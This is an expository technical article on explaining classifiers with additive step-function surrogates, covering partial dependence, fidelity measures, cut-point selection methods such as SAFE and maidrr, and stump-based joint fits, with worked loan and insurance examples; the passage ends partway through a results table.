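# Explaining a classifier with additive step functions of single features

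## What a step-function surrogate is

A step-function surrogate is a simple model that approximates a trained classifier's output by adding up piecewise-constant functions, one for each continuous input feature. Analysts build one when the classifier is too complicated to read, as a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees usually is. The plot of each function has a few flat levels, and analysts hope that people can learn from the plots how the classifier treats each feature.

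A classifier takes a case, described by a row of feature values, and assigns it to a class. It does so by way of a score, the number it outputs for that class. The score is either a probability p or the log-odds s of that probability, and one formula links the two:

s = ln(p / (1 − p)), or in the other direction p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Additive methods for classification usually work on the log-odds scale. Any real number is a valid log-odds, whereas a sum of several contributions can easily exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 1 to about 0.73 and log-odds of 3 to about 0.95.

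A black box here is a trained classifier that one can query for scores without examining its inner workings. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the black box's outputs, or built from them, to explain it. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to collect rows of feature values, get the black box f's output on each, and train a readable model on those pairs. The rows may be the black box's own training data or new ones, and the method doesn't use the true labels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a broader definition, counting any interpretable approximation of the original model as an explanation of it.

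The surrogates at issue here are additive models, which means that their output is a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each. With d features,

g(x) = b + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

This form predates its use on black boxes. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, started from logistic regression, where each feature adds a fixed multiple of its value to the log-odds, and replaced the multiple with a smooth curve. They also required each curve to average zero, so that the constant sets the overall level. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, call the one-feature functions shape functions and plot them for data on 1,030 samples of concrete. The plots show that strength depends almost linearly on the amount of cement but follows complicated curves for water and age, so a single slope for water or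 age would mislead.

A step function is constant on each of a set of intervals that make up a feature's range. Its cut points are the feature values where it changes level. Hastie and Tibshirani used smooth curves as shape functions, and Lou and colleagues also built shape functions from small decision trees. A tree that splits on only one feature is a step function of that feature. The sum of several such trees on the same feature is also a step function, with more cut points. In a step-function surrogate, every hⱼ in the formula is a step function.

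### A loan classifier in two plots

Suppose that a lender uses a black box to score applicants on the chance that they will repay. It takes two continuous features, annual income and debt ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments. An analyst has built a surrogate for it on the log-odds scale, with b = 0.9 and these two step functions:

| Feature | Lowest interval | Middle interval | Highest interval |
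|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand dollars a year) | under 30: −1.2 | 30 to under 60: +0.2 | 60 and over: +1.3 |
| Debt ratio | under 20%: +0.8 | 20% to under 40%: −0.2 | 40% and over: −1.7 |

Each row of the table can be drawn as a plot with the feature on the horizontal axis, three flat levels and two cut points. If 30% of applicants fall in the lowest income band, 50% in the middle one and 20% in the highest, the income levels average to zero across applicants, so a positive level means a better score than income gives on average.

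For an applicant who earns 45,000 dollars and has a debt ratio of 45%, the income plot gives +0.2 and the debt plot gives −1.7. Adding these to the constant gives log-odds of 0.9 + 0.2 − 1.7 = −0.6, a probability of about 0.35. If the debt ratio fell to 35%, the debt plot would give −0.2 and the total would be 0.9, a probability of about 0.71. For someone who earns 25,000 dollars, the same fall in debt ratio moves the log-odds from −2.0 to −0.5 and the probability from about 0.12 to 0.38. Both applicants gain 1.5 in log-odds, but the first applicant's probability rises by 36 percentage points and the second's by 26. A given change in debt ratio has the same effect for every applicant only in log-odds, the scale on which the surrogate adds.

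The plot also implies, oddly, that the score drops suddenly at a debt ratio of 40% and stays the same at every higher ratio. The black box's score may drop suddenly there, or it may fall gradually between 30% and 60%, and nobody can tell which from the plot alone.

### Partial dependence

One way to obtain a shape function from a black box is to compute its partial dependence on a feature, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced for boosted trees and recommended for any black box. Partial dependence is the black box's average score when one feature is set to a chosen value and the others keep their observed values. Over n rows of data, for feature j and value v,

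PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × [f(row 1 with xⱼ = v) + … + f(row n with xⱼ = v)]

Three applicants are few enough that we can do the calculation by hand. The last two columns of the table contain the log-odds that the lender's black-box model returns when the analyst replaces the debt ratio and leaves income unchanged.

| Applicant | Income | Actual debt ratio | Score at 30% | Score at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
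| A | 25 | 45% | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| B | 45 | 25% | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| C | 80 | 10% | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The partial dependence at 45% is (−1.9 − 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = −0.6. At 30% it is (−0.6 + 0.8 + 2.2) / 3 = 0.8. So the average score drops by 1.4 from 30% to 45%, close to the drop of 1.5 in the surrogate's debt plot. Repeating the calculation over a grid of values and subtracting the black box's mean score gives a whole shape function. This takes one pass over the data for every value on the grid. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) used 25 values and 300 rows, or 7,500 queries for each feature.

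The average hides the differences between the individual drops, which are 1.3 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.7 for C. No single debt plot can show all three, because the effect of debt depends a little on income (an interaction). Partial dependence describes a feature's effect completely if the black box's score is a function of that feature plus a function of the other features. Otherwise, Friedman wrote, a collection of such plots "can seldom provide a comprehensive depiction", though it often gives useful clues.

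Friedman objected to averaging the scores of applicants whose debt ratio really is 45%, instead of overwriting the ratio, because that average mixes in the effects of associated features. Heavily indebted applicants may also earn less, and the effect of their low income would then be counted as an effect of debt. But when features are correlated, overwriting can create applicants who hardly occur in the data, such as C with a debt ratio of 45%.

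### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs on unseen data. Accuracy concerns the true labels, in this case who actually repaid. Write fᵢ for the black box's score on row i, gᵢ for the surrogate's, and f̄ for the mean of the fᵢ. Two measures of fidelity are common, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) and R²:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ)²]

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

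RMSE is in the units of the score. R² has no units. It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the mean score, and negative for one that does worse. On their actual feature values, A, B and C get −1.9, 1.0 and 2.7 from the black box and −2.0, 0.9 and 3.0 from the surrogate, so the RMSE is 0.19 and R² is 0.99. A real test would need many more rows, none of them used to build the surrogate. Suppose all three applicants repaid. With a threshold at log-odds 0, the black box and the surrogate both misclassify A. The surrogate's mistake does not count against its fidelity, because a faithful surrogate has to reproduce the black box's errors too.

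A surrogate can be more faithful to its model and yet less accurate on the true values. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained a small and a large neural network to predict a numerical risk score from 42,506 loans with 22 features, then fitted additive surrogates made of trees to both. The small network's surrogate had better fidelity, with an RMSE of 1.15 against 1.74, because a cruder network is easier to copy. But it predicted the true risk scores less accurately, with an RMSE of 2.82 against 2.35, because a close copy of a crude network reproduces its errors.

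A surrogate can also be accurate but only moderately faithful to the black box, which is more dangerous for anyone reading the plots. Selbæk and Hammer added up partial dependence curves and tested the sums on held-out data. On classification tasks, the sums had an average AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.917 for the black boxes (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one). Yet across all 13 of their real datasets, including regression tasks, the average R² against the black boxes' outputs was only 0.70. Someone who saw only the AUC figures would think the curves captured nearly all of the black boxes' behavior.

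A fidelity figure such as R² also depends on the scale of the score, so it is hard to interpret unless the scale is reported with it. Some tree ensembles output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so the analyst has to clip the log-odds to a finite value. On one dataset where 60% of the predictions were exactly 0 or 1, Selbæk and Hammer measured an R² of −2.11 on the log-odds scale and traced it entirely to the clipping. They chose to explain probabilities instead. Tan and colleagues, whose black boxes were neural networks, fitted their surrogates to the log-odds.

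### Local surrogates, and additive models trained on labels

The loan surrogate is global because its one pair of plots covers every applicant, whereas a local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of a single case. To build a local surrogate, the analyst samples points near that case, queries the black box on them, and fits a simple model to the results, often giving the closest points more weight. Fidelity is easier to get this way, but the surrogate has less coverage, which is Poyiadzi and colleagues' term for the size of the region where it holds. In one demonstration, they fitted logistic regressions to a neural network with two input features, inside circles of different sizes around the same point. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. A feature's global plot can therefore rise while a local explanation gives that feature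 a negative effect, and both can be fair summaries of the same black box.

A surrogate is easy to confuse with an additive model trained directly on the labels, because both have the same formula and the same kind of plots. Hastie and Tibshirani, and Lou and colleagues, fitted additive models to make the predictions themselves. The plots of such a model are the model, so the question of fidelity doesn't arise. A surrogate's plots describe the black box, so they should look wrong wherever the black box is wrong. Tan and colleagues checked this with data from a known additive formula, which their large network learned well (RMSE 0.14) and their small one poorly (0.48). The small network's surrogate showed only the general shape of the true curves and missed their details, as expected if it was describing the network rather than the data.

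The usual reason to keep a black box rather than train an additive model in its place is accuracy. Lou and colleagues compared error rates on six classification tasks, scaled so that an additive model made of smooth curves scored 1.00. Plain logistic regression scored 1.22, their own tree-based additive model 0.94, and random forests, which can use interactions, 0.80. The gap was smaller for Selbæk and Hammer, whose additive model trained on the labels had an AUC of 0.900, against 0.917 for the black boxes. They take their results to favour keeping the black box and explaining it. That seems too quick, because by their own account the remaining gap comes from interactions, which one-feature plots leave out. A lender who keeps the black box for its extra accuracy is therefore relying on behaviour that the plots do not explain.

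### Faithful steps and readable steps

Anyone relying on a set of step plots first needs to know whether the steps are faithful to the black box and whether a person can actually inspect them. Neither guarantees the other. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation could spread its content over forty features, score well on their test and still be useless to a practitioner. Two plots with three levels each are easy to read, but they are no help if the black box's output changes gradually where the plots jump.

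FICO released a credit dataset for a 2018 competition and encouraged entrants to build models whose scores strictly rise or strictly fall with each of 16 features. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network without that constraint and examined the shape functions of its surrogates. Fifteen of the features behaved as expected. The sixteenth, the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account, had a rising curve when it should have had a falling one. When they varied that feature for each applicant in the network itself, the score rose for 70% of applicants. The plot had therefore exposed a real fault in the network, but it did not describe the network's behavior for the other 30%.

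## Choosing where the steps fall

A partial dependence curve has one value for each point on its grid, often dozens in all. To turn the curve into a step function, an analyst has to choose the cut points and then a level for each interval between them. The levels are easy to choose once the cut points are set, because the level with the smallest squared error is the average of the curve over the cases in the interval. Choosing the cut points is harder, and some common methods do it without using the black box.

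### What a coarse step function loses

Even with well-placed cut points, a step function can't follow a sloping curve exactly. The loss is easy to work out for a straight line. Let the feature x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the curve be h(x) = a + cx. A uniform variable on an interval of length L has variance L²/12, so the variance of the curve is c²/12. Now cut the range into m bins of equal width 1/m and give each bin its average level. Each bin then contains a piece of the same line over a length of 1/m, and the squared error around the level is c²/(12m²). This is the same in every bin, so it is also the mean squared error overall. As a share of the curve's variance, the loss is

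(c² / 12m²) ÷ (c² / 12) = 1/m²

Two bins lose 25% of the variance, three lose 11%, four lose 6.25% and ten lose 1%. These shares are the same for steep and gentle lines because the slope cancels. They are averages, so the error for an individual case can be larger. At the edge of a bin, the step is off by half the rise across that bin. With four bins, that is an eighth of the curve's range.

For a curve, the same calculation applies to each bin separately. If the curve's slope is about c within a bin of width w, the bin's mean squared error is about c²w²/12. One wide bin on a flat stretch therefore adds no error, and most of the cut points belong where the curve is steep. Adding bins reduces only this kind of error, not the error from interactions between features.

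### Bins that ignore the black box

Equal-width bins divide the feature's range into intervals of the same length, so a single extreme value can leave most cases in one bin. If one applicant in the lender's data earns a million dollars a year, four equal bins put everyone below about 250,000 dollars into the first. Quantile bins avoid this because each holds the same number of cases, and LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, uses quartiles by default. But quantiles depend only on how the cases are distributed, so the bin boundaries may not fall where the black box's score changes.

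For example, a feature might have six evenly spaced values, each shared by a sixth of the cases. The partial dependence at these values is, in order, 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.55, so the curve has three levels. Three equal-width bins and three quantile bins would both group the values into the pairs (0.10, 0.12), (0.11, 0.30) and (0.32, 0.55). The mean squared error is then 0.00745, or 29% of the curve's variance of 0.0261. Cutting after the third and fifth values also gives three bins, but reduces the error to 0.00007, or 0.3% of the variance.

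Another option is to choose cut points that people find natural. Standard binning tends to produce rules such as "age over 36.33". *BoolXLLM* (2026) uses a language model to suggest rounder thresholds, such as 35, based on the features' names, descriptions and units and the aim of the prediction. These thresholds may well make rules easier to read, but they are not evidence about any particular black box, because they come from descriptions of the features.

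### Change points on the partial dependence curve

SAFE (Surrogate Assisted Feature Extraction), introduced in *SAFE ML* (Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues, 2019), finds cut points by applying change-point detection to the black box's partial dependence curve. Change-point detection finds the times at which a series of measurements starts to behave differently, and SAFE uses the feature's value in place of time. A common version minimises the squared error within the segments plus a fixed penalty for every cut point, so a higher penalty leaves fewer steps. SAFE then turns each interval into a yes-or-no feature and trains a simple model, such as a logistic regression, on these features and the original labels. Confusingly, the paper uses "surrogate" for the black box and calls the simple model "refined".

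The first test of SAFE used 500 simulated cases in which the true effect of one feature was a step function with jumps at −3 and 2.5. SAFE divided that feature into three intervals and merged the 40 categories of a second feature into three groups that almost matched the true ones. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.736 on the raw features and 0.976 on the new ones, compared with 0.960 for the black box, an ensemble of boosted trees. The simulation favoured SAFE because the true effects consisted of steps.

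On six classification datasets, two of them simulated, the refined models beat the same type of model without SAFE in 22 of 24 comparisons and beat the black box in more than half. However, Gosiewska and colleagues split the data into training and test sets only once, and chose whichever of 25 candidate penalties performed best on the test set. This makes the refined models look better than they would on new cases.

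Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, ran a better test with 30 datasets, ten splits of each, and a penalty set by a statistical criterion. In one example, on a credit dataset, SAFE cut credit duration at 12 and 30 and the applicant's age at 28 and 44. In the resulting logistic regression, a duration above 12 and up to 30 adds 0.58 to the log-odds, and a longer one adds 1.11. Ages above 28 and up to 44 subtract 0.30, and higher ages subtract 0.54. This model had 25 coefficients and an AUC of 0.79, while logistic regression on the raw features had 49 coefficients and an AUC of 0.78.

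Over the whole benchmark the results are less favorable. In Gosiewska and Biecek's table, the SAFE model built from tuned boosted trees had a lower AUC than the trees on 22 of the 30 datasets and the same AUC, to two decimals, on the other eight. The average AUC was 0.86 for the tuned trees, 0.83 for the SAFE model and 0.84 for logistic regression on the raw features. Gosiewska and Biecek report no significant loss of AUC from SAFE, with p-values between 0.109 and 0.458, but they used a rank-sum test, which treats the two sets of AUC values as unrelated samples even though they come in pairs from the same datasets.

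This is more surprising because the boosted trees in the benchmark were decision stumps, trees with a single split, so they contained no interactions for SAFE to lose. The third black box was a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, which can use interactions. On the monks-problems-1 dataset, the support vector machine had an AUC of 1.00, but the SAFE model built from it had an AUC of only 0.71.

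### Optimal grouping with maidrr

Change-point detection is one way to divide a curve into segments. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, state the task as a minimisation problem and solve it exactly. Their procedure, maidrr, is meant for insurers, who in most jurisdictions have to document their pricing models for a regulator. For a feature with partial dependence values z₁, …, z_m, a candidate grouping replaces each value z_q by the average z̃_q of its group. If w_q is the share of cases with the q-th value and k is the number of groups, the loss is

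Σ_q w_q (z_q − z̃_q)² + λ · log₁₀(k)

The first term is the squared error, with weights that make common feature values count for more than rare ones. The second term penalises extra groups. Because it is logarithmic, doubling the number of groups always adds about 0.30λ, and the tenth group adds much less than the second.

The six values from before show how λ sets the number of steps. All the weights are 1/6. With one group, the average is 0.25, the squared deviations add up to 0.1564, and the error is 0.1564 / 6 = 0.02607. The best two groups come from cutting after the third value. Their averages are 0.11 and 0.39, and the error is (0.0002 + 0.0386) / 6 = 0.00647. For three groups the averages are 0.11, 0.31 and 0.55, and the error is (0.0002 + 0.0002 + 0) / 6 = 0.00007. A fourth group would separate 0.30 from 0.32 and bring the error down to 0.00003. Adding the penalty gives these losses,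 with the lowest in each column in bold:

| Groups k | Error | log₁₀(k) | Loss at λ = 0.01 | Loss at λ = 0.05 | Loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02607 | 0 | 0.02607 | 0.02607 | **0.02607** |
| 2 | 0.00647 | 0.301 | 0.00948 | **0.02152** | 0.03657 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.477 | **0.00484** | 0.02392 | 0.04778 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.602 | 0.00605 | 0.03014 | 0.06024 |

So the loss is lowest with three groups at λ = 0.01, two at λ = 0.05 and one at λ = 0.1. Three groups are best for every λ between about 0.0003 and 0.036, a more than hundredfold range, and the cut after the third value remains until λ reaches about 0.065. Cut points this stable reflect the shape of the curve. On a straight line, they would move from 1/2 with two groups to 1/3 and 2/3 with three. An analyst can therefore rerun the grouping with a few values of λ to see which cut points reflect the curve's shape. The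 useful values of λ depend on the scale of the score, because a curve ten times taller has a hundred times the squared error.

Trying every grouping quickly becomes impossible, since there are about 2.9 billion ways to cut 80 ages into eight groups. Henckaerts and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller problems. To find the best division of the first u values into v groups, the algorithm tries every possible start for the last group and adds that group's error to the best error, already known, for dividing the earlier values into v − 1 groups. For the 80 ages this takes some tens of thousands of comparisons. W. D. Fisher published a version of this method in 1958, which CRAN's *oneclust*, a package for the statistical language R, implements. The software that maidrr relies on can cluster millions of points in seconds on a single processor core, according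 to CRAN's *The ‘Ckmeans.1d.dp’ R package*.

For a continuous feature, maidrr groups only neighbouring values. Without this rule, a U-shaped curve for driver age would put some of the youngest and oldest drivers together, and the groups would not form readable intervals. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar, 2018) also uses dynamic programming to approximate a black box, but it divides the range of the black box's output. One interval of output can correspond to several separate regions of the features, so the method produces a set of regions, each with its own linear model, rather than one-feature plots.

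The full maidrr algorithm goes as follows:

1. Compute the black box's partial dependence on each feature, at every value that occurs in the data.
2. For each feature, find the best grouping for every k up to a maximum (15 in the tests) and keep the k with the lowest loss.
3. Drop every feature whose best k is 1. A single group means a flat step function, which adds the same amount to every case.
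4. Among the remaining features, pick out the pairs with strong interactions. For each pair, compute the partial dependence on both features together and subtract the two separate curves.
5. Group the combinations of values by what is left, with a separate λ and no rule about neighbours, and drop any pair whose best k is 1.
6. Fit a generalized linear model (GLM), the family to which logistic regression belongs, to the original target, with one coefficient for each group.

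For step 4, maidrr measures the strength of a pair by the H-statistic, which compares the joint partial dependence with the sum of the two separate ones. According to the guide to maidrr, the software ranks the pairs by this statistic and keeps the smallest set whose combined share of the total exceeds a cut-off. The two values of λ come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the GLM on part of the data and checks its predictions against the actual outcomes in the rest. The number of steps therefore depends on what helps to predict those outcomes as well as on the black box.

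The weights in the loss reduce the influence of rare values, but a group can still contain very few cases. *RHALE* (2023) addresses this for curves of accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence that adds up the black box's local slopes. It also uses dynamic programming to choose the bins, but requires each bin to contain a minimum number of cases, typically a twentieth of the dataset. If several divisions have similar errors, it favours the one with wider bins.

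### The motor insurance tests

Henckaerts and colleagues tested maidrr on six motor insurance portfolios with 4 to 19 features each. The black boxes were boosted trees that predicted the number of claims for each policyholder. This is a regression task, so the results carry over to classifiers only by analogy. They compared maidrr with a linear model and a decision tree of at most four levels, both trained on the black box's predictions. In the table, R² measures fidelity to those predictions. The added error is the percentage by which a surrogate's error on the actual claims exceeds the black box's. Both errors are Poisson deviances, a standard measure for counts.

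| Portfolio | Policyholders | R²: maidrr | R²: linear | R²: tree | Added error: maidrr | Added error: linear | Added error: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ausprivauto | 67,856 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.10% | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| bemtpl | 163,210 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49% | 1.15% | 1.68% |
| freMPL | 137,254 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.80% | 18.39% | 4.82% |
| freMTPL | 677,925 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.92% | 6.35% | 2.66% |
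| norauto | 183,999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| pricingame | 99,859 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.48% | 2.53% | 2.13% |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.64% | 4.79% | 1.97% |

maidrr had the lowest added error on every portfolio and the highest R² on five of the six. Henckaerts and colleagues find the R² results especially interesting because the other two surrogates learned from the black box's predictions, whereas the GLM in maidrr learned from the actual claims.

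SAFE and maidrr share this last stage. Both take the cut points from the black box but fit the heights of the steps to the labels, so the final model's accuracy is no evidence of its fidelity to the black box. On the Australian portfolio, ausprivauto, the GLM added only 0.10% to the error but missed 14% of the variance in the black box's predictions. Claims are largely a matter of chance, and 93% of the policyholders in that portfolio made none, so two models can disagree a good deal and still predict claims about equally well. Henckaerts and colleagues measured fidelity separately. Gosiewska and Biecek reported only AUC and the number of parameters, so their benchmark provides little evidence of how well SAFE's steps describe a black box.

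Even the R² of 0.90 can't be credited to the one-feature plots alone, because the GLMs could also include terms for pairs of features. The comparison also doesn't test the choice of cut points, since the linear model had no steps and neither alternative was a GLM with, say, quantile bins. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) comes closer to testing that choice. It applies the maidrr workflow to a combination of boosted trees and a neural network, and compares the result with a GLM whose bins come from smooth curves fitted directly to the claims. On held-out data, the black box's cut points gave a slightly lower deviance on all three portfolios in the comparison: 0.3805 against 0.3817 for the Australian data, 0.5308 against 0.5314 for the Belgian and 0.2738 against 0.2761 for the French. Only the French difference was statistically significant, and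 there the GLM built from the black box also had nine interaction terms that the other GLM lacked.

High averages can also hide large errors for unusual cases. For a high-risk profile in the French data, the black box predicted 0.519 claims and the GLM 0.361, although the two nearly agreed on low-risk and medium-risk profiles. For a high-risk profile in the Belgian portfolio, Henckaerts and colleagues found that the GLM's prediction was higher than the black box's, at 0.386 compared with 0.285.

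The grouping loses less of the original model if that model is additive. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) applied it to an explainable boosting machine without interactions, an additive model made of many small trees. On the scale where such a model adds its terms, its partial dependence on a feature is the feature's shape function plus a constant, so the only loss comes from replacing that function with coarser steps.

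### Cut points from the decision boundary

Partial dependence is an average score, and it may change at quite different places from the classifier's decision. A rise in the average probability from 0.02 to 0.10 can produce a cut point even if no applicant's class changes there. *Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis* (Piccialli, Romero Morales and Salvatore, 2022) instead uses counterfactuals to find where the class changes. The counterfactual of a case is the smallest change to its features that makes the black box put it in the other class, measured by both the size of the changes and the number of features changed.

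Suppose that the lender's black box approves applicants who earn 45,000 dollars if their debt ratio is below 41%, and that the data give ratios to a tenth of a percentage point. For an applicant with that income and a ratio of 45%, the counterfactual is a ratio of 40.9%. This is just across the boundary, so the cut point lies one small step back towards the applicant, at 41%. In general, if feature j has the value xⱼ in the original case and xⱼ′ in the counterfactual, and εⱼ is the smallest gap between its values in the data, the cut point is

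tⱼ = xⱼ′ + εⱼ · sign(xⱼ − xⱼ′)

and only features that change by more than εⱼ get one. Piccialli and colleagues repeat this for many cases and count how often each cut point turns up. A setting Q between 0 and 1 controls how many they keep. At Q = 0 they keep them all, and at higher values only the more frequent ones. A feature with no cut points drops out, much as a feature with k = 1 does in maidrr.

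They tested the method on six datasets with 10 to 191 features. The black box was again a set of 100 boosted stumps, but the simple model was a decision tree of depth three, so the experiment does not show how well these cut points work in an additive surrogate. Raising Q to 0.7 preserved the tree's accuracy on every dataset except magic, where the coarser bins gave many cases with different labels the same combination of intervals. Almost 20% of the training cases had a label that was in the minority for their combination, so any classifier that uses only the intervals must misclassify at least that many.

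Piccialli and colleagues compute counterfactuals only for cases that the black box classifies correctly. This makes sense for building an accurate tree, but it is a drawback for explaining the black box. The method may miss cut points at the boundaries around the black box's mistakes, which would make the surrogate less faithful.

The type of black box matters even more. Trees split features at thresholds, and the counterfactuals recover them. When Piccialli and colleagues replaced the boosted stumps with a linear support vector machine on one dataset, the cut points spread over almost the whole range of the features. A linear classifier weighs the features against each other, so the debt ratio at which it would refuse an applicant depends on the applicant's income, and there is no single debt ratio at which to put a step.

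## Fitting the steps of all features together

Partial dependence computes each curve separately, so the sum of the curves may not match the black box as closely as an additive model could. A joint fit chooses all the shape functions at once to minimise the squared error between their sum and the black box's scores on a set of rows.

The two approaches agree if the black box is additive, because both then recover its terms. They also agree if the features are statistically independent. They differ when the black box uses interactions and the features are associated with one another, which is common in practice.

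Suppose the lender has ten applicants. Two have a high income and low debts, one has only a high income, one has only low debts, and six have neither. The black box gives log-odds of 4 to applicants with both advantages and 0 to everyone else. To compute the partial dependence on income, the analyst first sets all ten incomes to high. The three applicants with low debts then score 4, so the average is 1.2. With all incomes set to low, everyone scores 0, so a high income appears to add 1.2. By symmetry, low debts appear to add the same amount. A joint least-squares fit instead gives each advantage 1.75.

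| Applicants | Black box | Sum of partial dependence curves | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage (6) | 0 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| One advantage (2) | 0 | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| Both advantages (2) | 4 | 2.48 | 3.25 |
| R² | | 0.69 | 0.77 |

When the analyst overwrites income, seven of the ten high-income applicants have high debts, compared with only one of three in the real data. The joint fit uses the feature combinations as they occur in the real data, and its R² of 0.77 is the highest any additive model can reach on these applicants.

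### How stumps add up to steps

Decision stumps are the simplest material for a joint fit. Let stump m compare feature j(m) with a threshold t_m, and let it add a_m to the score above the threshold and subtract a_m below it. The whole ensemble is then

F(x) = b + Σ_m a_m · sign(x_j(m) − t_m)

Each term depends on one feature, so we can group the terms by feature. The stumps for feature j add up to a function of x_j that is constant between neighbouring thresholds, because no sign changes there. A feature with K different thresholds therefore gets a step function with at most K + 1 levels. The regrouped sum is exactly equal to the original, regardless of the order in which the algorithm found the stumps.

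Suppose three stumps split on a patient's blood glucose, at 120, 150 and 180. Above their thresholds they add +0.8, +0.5 and −0.3 respectively, and below them they add the same values with the signs reversed.

| Glucose | Stump at 120 | Stump at 150 | Stump at 180 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| 120 to under 150 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 150 to under 180 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 1.6 |
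| 180 and over | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

The jump at each cut point is twice the stump's contribution: up 1.6, up 1.0 and down 0.6. For glucose above 180 the level is 1.0, which is lower than just before the cut but far above the level for glucose under 120. Someone who read only the third stump might wrongly conclude that glucose above 180 points to a healthy patient, so the stumps on a feature need to be added up before they are interpreted.

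The rewriting fails as soon as one tree splits on both glucose and age, because the tree's output then depends on the two together.

### DeforestVis

Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *DeforestVis*, present an interactive tool that explains a classifier with stumps. The tool runs AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm, on the class labels that the black box assigns to the training cases. All cases start with equal weight. AdaBoost picks a stump, adds up the weight of the cases that the stump misclassifies, and calls this share err. It gives the stump a voting weight of

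α = ln((1 − err) / err)

A stump with an error of 10% gets a weight of 2.20, one with 30% gets 0.85, and one with 50%, which is no better than guessing, gets 0. AdaBoost then increases the weight of the misclassified cases, so that classifying them correctly lowers the next stump's weighted error more. The final class is the sign of the weighted vote, so a stump's weight α is the contribution a_m in the formula above.

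DeforestVis trains 50 surrogates with more and more stumps and plots the fidelity of each, so the user can decide how much fidelity to give up for a shorter explanation. Fidelity here means the share of training cases on which the surrogate and the black box predict the same class. On a breast cancer dataset with 699 cases and nine features, 11 stumps matched the black box on every training case, and three matched it on more than 97%. On a diabetes dataset with 768 patients and eight features, the best surrogate reached about 96%, and one with eight stumps stayed above 90%.

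These figures make the job look easier than it usually is. The breast cancer classes are easy to separate. By Chatzimparmpas and colleagues' counts, one of the three stumps puts 505 of the 559 training cases on the correct side. None of the fidelity figures comes from unseen cases. The black box was also always an explainable boosting machine, which is built mainly from step functions of single features, so the surrogate was approximating a model of nearly its own form. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues chose it because it led to fewer rules than random forests or XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. It is not known how many stumps a neural network would need.

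Which features appear also depends partly on chance. The software let each stump choose only from a random subset of the features, whose size was the square root of the total, or three out of nine here. A stump may therefore split on a feature only because a better one was not in its subset.

The tool also lets users move a cut point. In the breast cancer example, an analyst notices that most cases with a cell-shape value between 0.2 and 0.25 are benign, and moves the cut point from 0.15 to 0.25. The analyst relies on a histogram of the true classes, so the change may make the surrogate more accurate, but the histogram is no evidence that the black box's output changes at 0.25. In the diabetes example, an imaginary hospital analyst finds six stumps on insulin, three voting for diabetes and three against, and adjusts the rules with the aim of replacing the black box. This aim is reasonable,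 but the edited surrogate is a new classifier and no longer explains the black box.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues interviewed five experts with five to seven years of experience in machine learning. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the experts also tried the tool on heart disease data, without a set task. They liked being able to reduce the number of stumps and round the thresholds. Two found the tool hard to learn, and others doubted that it would handle many features, cases or stumps. One thought the restriction to two classes was the tool's most serious limit. Another proposed that the list of test cases show the black box's predictions instead of the surrogate's, so that users could see whether the two models agree. The interviews collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone came to understand a classifier better.

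### Boosted trees fitted to log-odds

Tan and colleagues fitted their surrogates to a neural network's log-odds, by minimising the mean squared error

(1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − b − h₁(xᵢ₁) − … − h_d(xᵢ_d)]²

One version builds the shape functions from boosted trees. The algorithm cycles through the features, each time adding a small tree on that feature to reduce the error left by the current sum. Because single trees vary a good deal from sample to sample, the method averages many of them (bagging). The result is a step function for each feature, usually with many small steps. A second version uses smooth splines. Both versions need only one score from the network for each training row, however many features there are.

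Tan and colleagues compared the two joint fits with three sets of curves computed one feature at a time. These curves came from partial dependence, from averaged Shapley values (which divide each prediction among the features), and from an averaged measure based on the network's gradients. The table gives each method's RMSE against the outputs of a network with two hidden layers of 512 units.

| Surrogate | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
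|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, joint fit | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
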